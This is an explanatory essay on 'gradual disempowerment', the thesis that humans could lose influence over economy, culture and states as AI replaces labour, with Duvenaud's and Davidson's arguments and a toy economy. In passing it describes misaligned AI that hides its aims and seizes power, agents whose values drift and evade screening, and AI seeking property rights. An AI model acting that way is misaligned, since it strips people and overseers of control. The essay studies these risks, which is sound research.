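# Drifting institutions or drifting AI values: what gradual disempowerment accounts claim

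## What gradual disempowerment is, and what can drift

Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human labour and judgement. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud released in January 2025. A conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025. The idea reached a general audience in October 2026 with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

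Kulveit and five colleagues argue that incremental gains in AI capability could lead to an existential catastrophe without any coordinated power-seeking by AI systems, because AI would become more competitive than people in almost every role they now fill, including companionship. Firms and governments that kept people in those roles would lose ground to those that didn't. The outcome could be much the same as in the faster event that most writing about catastrophic AI risk concerns, in which an AI system develops aims its makers never intended, perhaps hides them, and eventually seizes enough power that nobody can stop it. In the plain-language summary of *Position*, the researchers say that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

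People disagree about how seriously to take these scenarios. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends more research on the problem but expresses great uncertainty about how likely any of the scenarios are. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, is more critical. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that the feedback loops in these scenarios only ever make matters worse. Societies also notice what is happening to them, argue about it and push back, and he thinks a forecast that leaves out such resistance is unlikely to come true as written.

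Delegating a job to a machine disempowers people when they no longer have a realistic way to take the authority back. This can happen even while they keep the formal right to decide. Delegation alone does not disempower them; *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people delegate decisions all the time and keep ways to change the objective or take the authority back.

Disempowerment is relative when people's share of influence shrinks as that of AI systems grows, even if people stay numerous and grow richer. It is absolute when people can no longer obtain the resources they need, even for basic sustenance. Gradual disempowerment differs from power concentration, in which a few humans gain control at the expense of the rest, because all humans lose control.

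### Societal systems, and why they serve people at all

A societal system is a large arrangement, such as an economy, a culture or a state, that people influence and that shapes their lives. "Institution" has the same broad sense here, so it includes markets as well as ministries. Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that these systems are currently fairly well aligned with people, meaning that they broadly reward and produce what people want. One can accept this without thinking the systems benign. 80,000 Hours acknowledges the wars and pollution but bases the claim on the net result, which is a larger, richer and longer-lived human population.

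Societal alignment is the extent to which a societal system produces what people want. People maintain it explicitly through deliberate action, such as voting or choosing what to buy. They also maintain it implicitly, because the system needs human labour and thought to run and so cannot stray too far from what the people inside it will tolerate.

The paper uses coffee as an illustration. People want coffee and pay for it, and the economy responds by growing, roasting and delivering it, with no official in charge of the nation's supply. To that extent the economy is aligned with a human preference, and buying coffee is the explicit part of that alignment. The example can be extended to the implicit part, which comes from the economy's need for human workers. Growers, drivers and baristas work only on terms they accept, and they spend their wages on other people's goods, including coffee.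 If machines took over all of those jobs, people would want coffee as much as before, but many would have lost the income that let them buy it, and firms would no longer need to keep them content as workers.

This implicit support is hard to appreciate, Kulveit and colleagues say, because nobody has seen a society without it. They grant that states have seized property and revoked rights, and that ideologies have driven people to genocide. But every such regime still depended on people, so some people kept some leverage, and systems that could not meet basic human needs collapsed. They worry that AI could remove this protection. Once the economy, culture and states rely less on people, both explicit and implicit control weaken, and trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when money is used to buy policies that make more money.

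Institutional drift is the process in which a societal system comes to serve people less well over time. Jedlička summarises the paper in nearly these terms, as institutions that slowly cease to serve human interests. The definition doesn't specify the goals of any AI system, so drift might occur with AI systems that do exactly as their owners ask, with AI systems that have acquired aims of their own, or with some mixture of the two. Readers of the paper disagree about which of these it describes.

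### AI values and the target of alignment

AI values are the goals and dispositions that guide an AI system's behaviour. The term doesn't imply that the system has feelings or is conscious, and "AI goals" means the same thing. Researchers infer these values mostly from what a system does across many situations.

An alignment target is the person, company, institution or text that developers train an AI system to follow. Texts have become the most visible targets. Anthropic uses one called *Claude's Constitution* to train its Claude models. Joe Carlsmith, a principal author of that document, defines an AI constitution as "a description of the intended values and behavior for ..." (quoted in Lawfare). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a similar text called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a model may receive instructions from the company, from developers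 who build on its models and from users, and that instructions with higher authority prevail when they conflict.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its alignment target calls for. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that we can test whether a system is aligned only after specifying the target. The paper identifies three difficulties in doing so: a normative one (deciding what the target ought to be), an epistemic one (finding out what people in fact want and what an action will lead to), and a dynamic one (the target itself changes). For a government or a market, the term should be "societal misalignment", because an economy can be societally misaligned even if every AI system in it is well aligned.

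In single-single alignment, one AI system reliably does what one principal, such as a person or a firm, wants. Much technical safety work aims at something close to this. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

Misalignment can also occur without drift. A system can have faulty goals when it is released and keep them for as long as it runs.

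### Four things "AI values change" can mean

AI value drift is a change over time in AI values, as distinct from a change in a system's tasks, owners or surroundings. This definition doesn't specify which system has changed, and people use the phrase "AI values change" for at least four different events.

A single deployed system may change while people are using it. *Value drift*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, suggests that such a system might come to interpret its goals differently as it learns. Most models today have limited room to change this way, because developers release a fixed snapshot and later replace it with another. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* contrasts this practice with continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its behaviour as it serves users, so training and deployment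 merge.

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal imagine such a system, Agent-0, which has the long-term memory it needs for months of research. Sometimes it thinks about moral philosophy and decides to revise its values, and sometimes it notices that its attitude to, say, democracy has changed and can't tell why. They develop this example into what they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which is that enough successive modifications will generally make an aligned system misaligned, even if developers keep screening it with fixed and unreliable tests. They doubt the hypothesis, at least for current agents. In their small experiment, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters hardly drifted, while GPT-4o-mini grew more misaligned and then less so, which is not what the hypothesis predicts.

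A milder version of in-place change has already occurred in practice. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of how AI agents fail their users, includes "accumulated behavioral drift", citing a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly talked it into cutting prices and giving away goods. It set prices to zero, bought a live fish, and went broke. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports a similar weakness in tests, where many agents drifted from their goals under pressure from their accumulated context, though most of the models had done extremely well on short, single-turn tests.

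Whether the vending agent's values changed, or only its conduct, depends on what counts as the same system. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) lists five things a language model's "I" could refer to: its weights (the numbers that training fixes), the particular running instance, the model family, a goal, or a set of preferences. If the system is its weights, nothing about the vending agent changed, and a fresh start would restore its earlier behavior. If the system is the running instance, with three weeks of haggling in its memory, then something did change. If a system is whatever pursues a certain goal, value drift is impossible by definition, because a new goal makes a new system. This report follows ordinary usage, which falls between the weights and the instance and treats a deployed assistant as the same system as long as it keeps running with a continuous memory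 or receives small updates.

The values of AI in use can also change when a new model replaces an old one. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 standard games, among them the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Among OpenAI's smallest models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's models, it rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. A firm that upgraded its negotiating agent within the same brand could therefore get one that behaves very differently. Size accounts for part of the OpenAI result, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also finds that measured values change across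 generations of the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, and that instruction tuning, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, shifts them within a single generation. Affonso calls the change between generations drift, although no individual model in the data changed.

The mix of AI systems in use can change even if every model stays the same. Claude Opus 4.6, the most cooperative model in Affonso's study, cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time. If half the agents in a marketplace ran on that model and half on GPT-5 Nano, a simple average would put cooperation at 36.5 per cent. If nine in ten ran on GPT-5 Nano, the average would fall to 8.5 per cent. These averages are crude, since models respond to whoever they are playing. Someone who watched only the marketplace would conclude that AI had become less cooperative. Selection can have the same effect on a population of agents.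 Clymer and colleagues describe how developers catch and correct the misaligned agents they can detect, while the undetectable ones stay in service and their share grows.

Finally, a developer can rewrite the alignment target. *How to specify an alignment target* describes three steps in making one, from a high-level idea, through a specification that the public can read, to a form that can guide an AI's training. Developers may revise any of these. Anthropic did so publicly in January 2026 with *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which announced a new text that the company uses in training and that explains at length the reasons behind its intentions. The announcement also says that Claude's outputs might not always match the text. A model's behavior and values change only if the company trains it on the new target, but a model that followed the old text perfectly may be misaligned with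 the new one as soon as it is published.

Only a change inside one deployed system is AI value drift in the strict sense. Replacing one system with another, or shifting the mix of systems in use, can alter the values at work in society just as much, so some writers call these drift too. This wider use is defensible if the writer says which system they think has changed. A rewritten target is a company's decision, and may be entirely deliberate.

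### The two freezing questions

To sort accounts of gradual disempowerment, it helps to ask whether the harm would still follow if AI values stayed fixed, and whether it would still follow if institutions stayed fixed instead.

Freezing AI values means that current AI systems, their successors and the mix of systems in use keep today's goals and dispositions. This rules out both the strict and the wider kind of AI value drift, but AI abilities may still grow and companies may still give AI systems new jobs. Freezing institutions means that rules, incentives and the reliance on human labour stay as they are, whatever happens inside the AI systems. Freezing values or institutions doesn't imply that they are good. Each freeze is tried separately, which gives four possible combinations of answers. The examples in the table are deliberately small.

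| | Harm still follows with institutions frozen | Harm stops with institutions frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Harm still follows with AI values frozen | Neither kind of drift is necessary. A video service already rewards viewing time, and a more capable AI with the same goal makes its videos harder to switch off. | Institutional drift is necessary. Trading firms replace their staff with obedient AI systems until no board can overrule the machines without a collapse in the share price. |
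| Harm stops with AI values frozen | AI value drift is necessary. An AI shop manager with a long memory gradually learns from customers to give the stock away, while the shop's owners and rules stay the same. | Both changes are necessary. A shopping app starts to take money from brands and retrains its neutral assistant to favour them. |

The shopping app shows how to classify a rewritten target. Freezing institutions would be enough to protect the customer, because the company would never change its policy. Freezing AI values would also be enough, because the assistant would keep giving neutral advice however often the policy changed.

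The video service's cell covers two different situations. In the video service example, nothing drifts. The incentive was bad from the start, and greater ability makes its effects worse, a possibility that Kulveit and colleagues include among their six core claims. But a harm could also fall in that cell because institutional drift and AI value drift were each sufficient to cause it, so stopping only one would not prevent it. Freezing both at once distinguishes the two situations, because it would stop a harm with two sufficient causes but not the harm from the video service.

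## Institutions drift while AI systems do as they are told

On one reading of gradual disempowerment, people lose influence even though AI systems keep doing the jobs people gave them, because the economy, culture and states stop needing people. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, defended this thesis in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in August 2025. He said that even if developers learn to align AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly all tasks) with particular people or groups, civilisation as a whole might still head towards something nobody wants, probably "growth for growth's sake".

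### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims, which run roughly as follows:

1. Societal systems are fairly well aligned with people today, but not automatically.
2. People keep them aligned both explicitly and implicitly.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both supports weaken, and the systems might drift.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
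5. Misalignment in one system can worsen misalignment in the others.
6. If they become more and more misaligned, especially all at once, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

None of the six mentions a change in AI goals. The claim about bad rewards doesn't require institutions to change either, as in the example of the video service that rewards viewing time. Duvenaud adds that loyal AI wouldn't help there, because even if every video maker had one, the market would still pay for clickbait and the AI would help make it. The argument depends mostly on the claim that reliance on people keeps institutions in line. The harm from losing that reliance requires institutions to drift, and it wouldn't occur if they kept relying on human labour as much as they do now.

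*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the framework depends on there being enough alignment now for people to notice trouble and correct it. If that has been overestimated, everything built on it needs to be re-examined. Kulveit and colleagues say in a footnote that they only mean to show that AI threatens whatever alignment exists. I think this is enough to defend the prediction, since a badly aligned state can still get worse. It does less to defend the remedies, most of which assume a public that can recognise the problem.

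### The economy

According to the paper, wages make up about 60 per cent of US GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent. The two shares overlap because much of the money people earn in wages is counted again when they spend it. The figures show that firms depend on ordinary people both as workers and as customers.

Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions' dependence on workers to end first. Competition would push even firms that are fond of their human workers to replace them. For example, Duvenaud says that once machines operate more safely than people, a hospital that insists on a human surgeon will look as irresponsible as one that lets a child operate.

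Economists commonly reply that there is no fixed stock of jobs for machines to use up, and Duvenaud partly accepts this. By the principle of comparative advantage, even a worker who is worse at everything can be worth hiring for the tasks where the gap is smallest, because the better producer's time is scarce. So in a frictionless market, people can always find work at some wage above zero. Duvenaud answers that hiring someone has costs beyond the wage, which is why firms wouldn't want to employ 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, added that the wage might be less than it costs to feed a person, and that a human in a fast automated process could do net harm by slowing it down and adding errors.

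Investment in people would then fall. Duvenaud expects investors to question paying for education when the same money earns more in machines, and this lower investment would make people even less competitive. As wages shrink, firms would increasingly produce for other firms, governments and the owners of capital.

Duvenaud thinks the early decades could be very pleasant, with cheap goods, better services and something like a luxury apartment for everyone. He puts the danger later, after the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce again. He imagines a family living quietly on an acre while everyone else comes to see them as "criminally decadent", because the same energy could run millions of virtual minds. He points out that property taxes already push some older people out of houses bigger than they need, and that forcing the family out would be the same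 policy on a larger scale.

Wiblin objected that the Earth holds a tiny part of the solar system's resources, so the machine economy could leave it to humans while giving up very little. Duvenaud asked who would promise to do that. If monkeys live in a forest beside a growing city, a single government can protect the forest. Without one, the city expands plot by plot, and whoever lives next to the last trees has a strong reason to clear them. This seems right, but it makes the outcome depend on how well future powers coordinate, which Duvenaud calls the fuzzy part of the story. The early steps, in which firms replace workers and wages become a smaller share of income, need far fewer assumptions.

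### Culture

Culture here means the ideas, norms, stories and habits that people pass on to each other. Kulveit and colleagues treat it as something that evolves, as practices vary and some spread while others die out. Until now every idea has needed human hosts, and ideas that ruined their hosts tended to spread badly. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, as he describes it, rejected both violence and sex and did not last. People have still held plenty of cruel and self-destructive beliefs, so the need for human hosts only loosely limits how harmful a culture can become.

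AI could remove the limit in stages. AI systems already write and draw for human audiences. They also carry ideas between people, because someone who spends half the working day talking to a chatbot picks up its framing. Later, AI systems could make up much of the audience. An idea could then spread widely without any person finding it attractive or useful, and harm to humans would no longer slow it down.

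Duvenaud gave a small example from the month of the interview. OpenAI had tried to retire GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, but backed down after an outcry from users who had formed close relationships with the older model. He said that nobody had planned this, and that it steered computing resources towards a particular AI. He also conceded that it was not disempowerment, since people wanted more GPT-4o and got it. If anything, the episode shows that human preferences still decided which models survived in 2025. He worries about what will happen to that selection when people make fewer of the decisions.

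Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups, replied to the paper that as long as people have money they will remain the main customers for culture, so producers will keep serving them. Duvenaud agrees that this market would survive, but expects it to become a small niche beside a much larger and faster culture that machines make for machines. If so, cultural disempowerment in the long run follows mostly from economic disempowerment. He thinks culture matters more in its own right early on, while people still have votes and vetoes, because anyone who wants to overcome those votes has a strong incentive to use AI to change people's minds.

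Of the three systems, culture fits least well with the idea of AI systems that never change. A chatbot that holds people's attention because its owner told it to is following instructions. But, as the paper also notes, AI systems that pick up ideas from each other might start to behave differently.

### States

Taxpayers can stop working or leave, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak or quietly ignore an order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could make all three groups unnecessary. The state could live on taxes from AI profits, automate its police and army, and run its offices with AI systems. Elections might continue, but the government would lose much of its practical reason to care about the result.

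They compare this with rentier states, which live on oil or other natural wealth and need little from their citizens. Political scientists have argued for decades about how strong that pattern is, and Duvenaud gives an example on each side. In Saudi Arabia, as he describes it, oil money pays for comfortable positions, but the people who hold them have very little political freedom and can lose them if they make trouble. Norway also has oil, but a strong democratic government committed itself to sharing the wealth. So a state can stop needing its people's taxes and still treat them well, at least if it was democratic beforehand and still needs them for other things. With AI, it might not need them for those things either.

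Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. He said he wouldn't much fear a government run by machines if it still depended on people in important ways, but would greatly fear one run by humans if it didn't. This is a very clear statement of the institutional reading, because it makes the values of whoever is in charge matter less than whether they need people.

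He supported it with a historical example, citing the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Prussia began educating its people in the 1700s, he said, because armies with muskets needed educated soldiers. The elites disliked this, but military competition forced them to accept it. If competition pushed states to empower citizens when they were useful, it could push states to disempower them once they no longer are.

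His recent examples come from Canada. He believes the government ended COVID lockdowns sooner than public health officials wanted because the economy needed people at work. During a bad fire season, New Brunswick banned walks in the woods but let industrial activity continue. The lockdown example depends on his guess about the government's motives. The forest ban is stronger evidence because it treated activity that earns money differently from activity that doesn't, though one ban in one summer can't show much.

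Wiblin pressed Duvenaud on why a democracy would turn on its own citizens. Duvenaud answered that people who had lost their jobs and lived on government payments would have plenty of time and a great deal at stake, so many would become full-time activists. A state in which 30 or 40 per cent of people could block roads all day might not survive, so it would restrict protest. Wiblin noticed a tension in this, since the same people are too weak to defend their rights but strong enough to frighten the state. Duvenaud accepted the description. He said their agitation would provoke the crackdown, and the state would no longer have its old reason for tolerating it, which was that the economy needs people to move about freely. Wiblin was still not sure that governments would feel so much pressure. The argument does show that repression would do less economic damage, but it is less clear whether governments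 would choose it. That probably depends on how hard they are competing with each other.

### Why one system cannot rescue another

The obvious remedy is to use whichever system still works to repair the others. For example, voters could tax AI profits to pay everyone an income, or the public could shame companies into keeping human staff.

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why this may fail. Companies that profit from replacing people could spend the money winning over the politicians and public who might restrain them. If the state replaces lost wages with a basic income, people come to depend on the state for their livelihoods just as it stops depending on them. The state then has to be better aligned than before, with less to keep it that way. Duvenaud adds that the payments would turn citizens into rivals. When people earn a living by producing things, one person's success rarely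 harms another. When they live on a shared fund that their work does nothing to enlarge, each group does best by arguing that it deserves more than the others, and the government has to decide whose way of life to support.

The incentives to adopt AI also apply across institutions, because qualities such as speed, low cost and reliability make it attractive in newsrooms and ministries as well as warehouses. People therefore can't count on one system staying in human hands while they repair the rest. The pressures arrive everywhere at about the same time, which is the reason for the sixth claim's emphasis on the possibility of correlated misalignment.

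*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), by Subramanyam Sahoo, describes one such process inside government. When AI systems allocate resources to whatever attracts the most attention, careful human deliberation looks slow and expensive. Officials reasonably hand over more decisions, and people lose the skills they would need to question them. Eventually nobody can contest the results, and the arrangement becomes permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that each act of delegation can be sensible even as together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. Sahoo presents the sequence as a causal chain, but argues for each link and does not measure it. A legislature that kept its own expert staff might break the chain early.

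Duvenaud argues that people may see this coming and still fail to agree to stop, and his best example is the AI industry. Several heads of AI companies became convinced that AI was an existential danger, and each concluded that they had to build their own laboratory to have any say. He says these are the people one would hope could coordinate, and they have already failed to.

### Every system follows its instructions

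The best support for the institutional reading is in the paper's discussion of reducing the risk, where Kulveit and colleagues write that societal systems can drift "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

An AI system that does as it is told pursues the local goal its institution gives it. Suppose an insurer tells its AI to cut the cost of claims, a news site tells its AI to keep people reading, and a ministry tells its AI to clear the backlog of appeals. All three succeed. A woman whose claim the insurer has wrongly refused now finds that nobody at the company can reconsider it, that the news site has no reporter looking into such cases, and that the ministry rejects her appeal in four seconds. No one asked for that combination, and an audit of any one of the three systems would find it working as intended. *AI Alignment Is Neither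 Solvable nor Sufficient* makes the general claim that aligned systems can form a harmful collective, and that even an aligned collective can go wrong once it meets human institutions and changing incentives.

Duvenaud has held to this reading since. When Wiblin said that the paper emphasised human versus AI control, Duvenaud disagreed and said it was about how well current institutions are aligned and how they become less so as AI takes over work from people. He fears losing whatever people value that doesn't help anyone compete. He thinks sight and memory will survive because any future being will find them useful, but that this doesn't protect children's laughter, family farms or particular languages.

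He thinks the most likely future begins with some gradual disempowerment and then ends abruptly, in a coup or a failure of alignment. The paper's point, he says, is that a similar loss of control could happen without the abrupt part. So the institutional reading is a claim about what would be enough to disempower people, and someone can accept it while expecting AI to go wrong in a more familiar way first. He puts the chance that almost everything he values will be gone by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, without dividing the figure between fast and gradual routes. He says it would fall to 5 or 10 per cent if he counted a world of flourishing but alien competitors as good, which means much of his pessimism comes from his view of what is worth keeping.

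Duvenaud discussed how property rights could erode and why aligning AI to humanity might become unpopular in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 podcast, *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*. After helping to organise a workshop on life after AGI, he said in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory" in which human interests are respected. His co-author Raymond Douglas says in *Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects* that their paper was mostly about how things might go wrong and that much of the interest since has been in solutions. He lists projects that he thinks a motivated undergraduate could advance in 10 to 20 hours, which suggests that little work had been done.

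### A toy economy

A small invented model illustrates how people could lose control of spending without any change in AI goals. Kulveit and colleagues don't use this model.

Let an economy produce 100 units of output a year, of which 60 go to wages and 40 to the owners of capital. Let *a* be the share of labour that firms have automated, and assume that the wages saved go to the owners. Let *s* be the share of capital income whose use no human decides, such as profits that a company's AI managers reinvest under a standing instruction to grow. The fraction of all income that people direct, *H*, is then what remains of wages plus the capital income that humans still decide how to use:

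H = 0.6(1 − a) + (1 − s)(0.4 + 0.6a)

| Labour automated (*a*) | Capital income no human directs (*s*) | Wages | Capital income that people direct | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 60 | 30 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 30 | 35 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 6 | 18.8 | about 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 6 | 70.5 | about 0.77 |

In the first three rows, the share of the economy's income that people direct falls from nine-tenths to a quarter, even though every AI system does what its owner tells it to do. The share falls because firms give AI more work and leave it more money to manage.

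The formula simplifies to H = 1 − s(0.4 + 0.6a). If *s* is zero, *H* stays at 1 however much labour firms automate, because every unit of income still belongs to somebody who decides how to spend it. Automation matters because it lowers the minimum share of income that people direct. With no automation, people would direct 60 per cent of income through their wages even if no human decided anything about capital, but with 90 per cent automation that minimum falls to 6 per cent and the rest depends on *s*. This minimum represents implicit alignment in the model.

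The last row holds *s* at 0.25 while automation rises to 90 per cent. People still direct 76.5 of the 100 units of income, so humanity as a whole does not appear to lose control, but 70.5 of those units belong to owners of capital and only 6 to workers. To give workers back their original 60, the state would have to take 54 of the 94 units of capital income every year, or about 57 per cent. Firms used to pay workers that money because they needed them, but now workers would receive it only as long as the government chose to collect it.

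The model does not include growth. If automation also raised output tenfold, people in the third row would direct about 248 units, nearly three times the 90 they started with, and most would probably feel richer. Their disempowerment would be relative, and it would become absolute only if the rest of the economy began to outbid them for things in fixed supply, such as land.

### Why the undirected share might rise

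Whether humanity as a whole loses control, or only most people do, therefore depends on *s*. Someone who expects *s* to stay low will conclude that the owners keep power, as some argue. Kulveit and colleagues need reasons to expect *s* to rise, and Duvenaud offers several.

He mainly argues that owners would stop understanding what they own. He compares them with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who held the land and the political connections but mostly had no part in the vast new source of wealth that appeared. By his understanding, they even ended up a little poorer while the country became much richer. His other case is the monarchy. Kings once had absolute power, but control moved step by step to Parliament and the press until the king was a figurehead. A human owner of a machine economy hundreds of times the size of today's might likewise be formally in charge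 of something too fast and complicated to steer. People who insisted on steering it would do worse than those who let the machines run it, just as a human surgeon would do worse than a machine surgeon.

Competition could also raise *s* without any owner changing their mind. Suppose a quarter of capital belongs to firms whose AI managers reinvest all profits automatically, while the rest belongs to firms whose owners spend half the profits and choose where to reinvest the other half. If both earn 10 per cent a year, the first group grows at 10 per cent and the second at 5. The automatic firms hold about 46 per cent of capital after 20 years and about 68 per cent after 40, so *s* more than doubles although every firm keeps its original policy. Real returns would fall as capital piled up, and some owners would sell their shares and spend the money.

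The historical comparisons are weaker than they look, because aristocrats and kings lost out to other people, who had their own ambitions and could organise. Obedient AI managers have no such ambitions, so an owner who told them to stop reinvesting and pay out the money would get it. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't go on collecting a small rent forever. He claims they would be vulnerable, as useless heads of an economy they don't understand.

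Wiblin suggested another route, in which some AI systems campaign for legal personhood and property rights and eventually get them. Duvenaud agreed that excluding the most productive beings from power forever looks unstable. If AI systems could own things, *s* could rise towards 1 without any owner being careless. But an AI that spends money on its own preferences is no longer simply following its owner's instructions, so this route depends on AI values, unlike the rest of the case. The figurehead case supports the institutional reading better.

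Even there, the value of *s* depends on how we count control that nobody uses. British monarchs can still formally refuse to approve a law, but none has done so since 1708. If shareholders could take back decisions from AI managers whenever they liked, those decisions could reasonably be counted as theirs, and *s* would be low. If taking them back would ruin the company, *s* would be high. The same company could be described either way until somebody tried to intervene.

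## The view that it comes down to misaligned AI or a few people in power

Tom Davidson thinks the claim that all humans would lose out fails because an owner who can take money back from obedient AI managers at any time has not lost control of it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, he argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end in power concentration. If the AI systems are faithful, their owners stay in charge and everyone else loses influence to them. If the owners lose out too, something was probably wrong with the AI. Davidson has not heard a version that disempowers everybody without misalignment and is about as plausible as a power-seeking AI or an AI-enabled coup. He therefore calls gradual disempowerment "a useful lens on the risks of power concentration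 and misalignment" and doesn't count it as an important separate risk.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a similar pair of risks for AI that arrives quickly. A misaligned AGI may disempower humanity, because power and resources help with almost any goal. An aligned AGI does what certain people want, and those people could use it to take control of everyone else however they chose.

Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence gradually. He agrees that states will have less reason to look after citizens whose labour they don't need, and he finds the paper's mechanisms much more convincing when he imagines a small elite staying in power. Nobody would have to plan this, since the elite would only have to let markets and cultural change continue. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research group Forethought, similarly told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025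 that extreme power concentration could come about gradually as well as through coups. The dispute is therefore about whether the elite would lose influence too.

### Who owns the machines

Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages. But a small fraction of them will still own capital, and superhuman AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to humans, as in the toy economy when the undirected share is zero.

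AI systems might earn wages, but Davidson expects competition to push their pay down to roughly what it costs to run them, because anyone with chips can make more copies. If a copy costs a dollar an hour to run and earns five, people will make more copies until the rate falls close to a dollar, leaving each AI with almost nothing to save. If pay stayed well above running costs, the state could tax it at more than half and give the money to people.

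A commenter replied that by this reasoning companies could never grow either, since competition also drives their revenue towards their costs. Some companies do grow, through economies of scale or network effects, and some AI systems might too. Another problem raised in the comments is that an AI's consumption can be hard to distinguish from its investment. An AI that buys a bigger data centre may be preparing to serve more customers or may be spending on itself, and a tax office would struggle to tell which. Davidson found this interesting, partly because it could tip the economy towards what AI systems want even if nobody paid them wages.

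He doesn't see why competition would give AI systems property of their own. A person can compete by letting an unsupervised AI make as much money as possible, and still own the proceeds.

Jan Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's post that people in the US or the UK tend to see property rights as very stable, although they depend on a state to enforce them. Any tax that pays people an income also depends on the state, so people would depend on the state more once wages are gone. Davidson asked why they would depend on it more than they do today, when property already relies entirely on enforcement. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that theft does limited damage to people who can still earn, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

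This is a good reply for most people. It works less well for those who control the state, because they decide whose property the state protects, so it tends to support the power concentration half of Davidson's claim. A reader commenting on the essay *Give AIs a stake in the future* makes the political side of the same argument, citing the European aristocracy as an example of how groups that lose all their economic power have rarely, if ever, kept their political power. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes a similar case and adds that AI that replaces labour would make existing powers more effective and harder to dislodge.

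Owning capital also helps only those who can buy the right capital. Kulveit stresses how hard it is to index an economy during a technological upheaval, and a reader of *Give AIs a stake in the future* links this difficulty to the post *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. An index fund holds publicly traded companies, and the biggest winners may be private. The person answering for Kulveit noted that most people in the US and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers. The economist Phil Trammell, interviewed for Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, says the privatisation of returns is already concentrating wealth.

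Another commenter pointed out that these restrictions keep out AI systems at least as firmly as people. The restrictions explain why some humans would pull ahead of others, but not how AI systems would pull ahead of humans who have the same access and equally good AI advice.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) suggests how far ownership could shift without any AI owning anything. In its model, foreign owners who collect untaxed rents from a country's automated economy and reinvest them end up with about 70 per cent of the country's capital. If pricing power raises the rent to a quarter of output, their share reaches about 80 per cent, though a digital levy combined with a withholding tax brings it back to the low forties. If the rent approaches half of output and goes untaxed, public finances reach the point of insolvency. A simulation can't establish which of these rents is realistic,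 but the results fit both sides of the dispute, since the capital goes to a few people, as Davidson expects, and the state that is supposed to protect everyone else runs out of money.

### Who decides what people want

On culture, Davidson adds to the argument that people with money will remain the main customers by saying that they will learn from one another's choices. AI may exploit psychological weaknesses, as TikTok already does, but the people it exploits will visibly do badly and lose status and influence, so others, including later generations, will copy those who visibly do well by choosing things that help them flourish. He grants the paper's point that ideas could spread without human hosts, but argues that even an ideology in favour of human extinction would have to appeal to customers who have strong instincts not to die.

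Kulveit thinks this view is too economic. Economists usually treat preferences as given, but culture largely creates them, so anyone who produces most of the culture also shapes what customers want. For example, he says, anonymous accounts in political discussions on Twitter influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people in India and Pakistan who run them and live mainly on what their posts earn. Davidson replied that ideas that are bad for Musk have generally reduced his influence, and that people would own the AI systems producing the culture.

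Ownership may not do much to protect culture. The person answering for Kulveit asked why humans already produce clickbait, and imagined people owning shares in companies that compete to make the most irresistible posts. Each shareholder would have some control over their company, but none would have chosen the resulting culture. Davidson's opponents seem to have the stronger argument on this point, although a damaged culture is still some way from one in which the rich lose their money.

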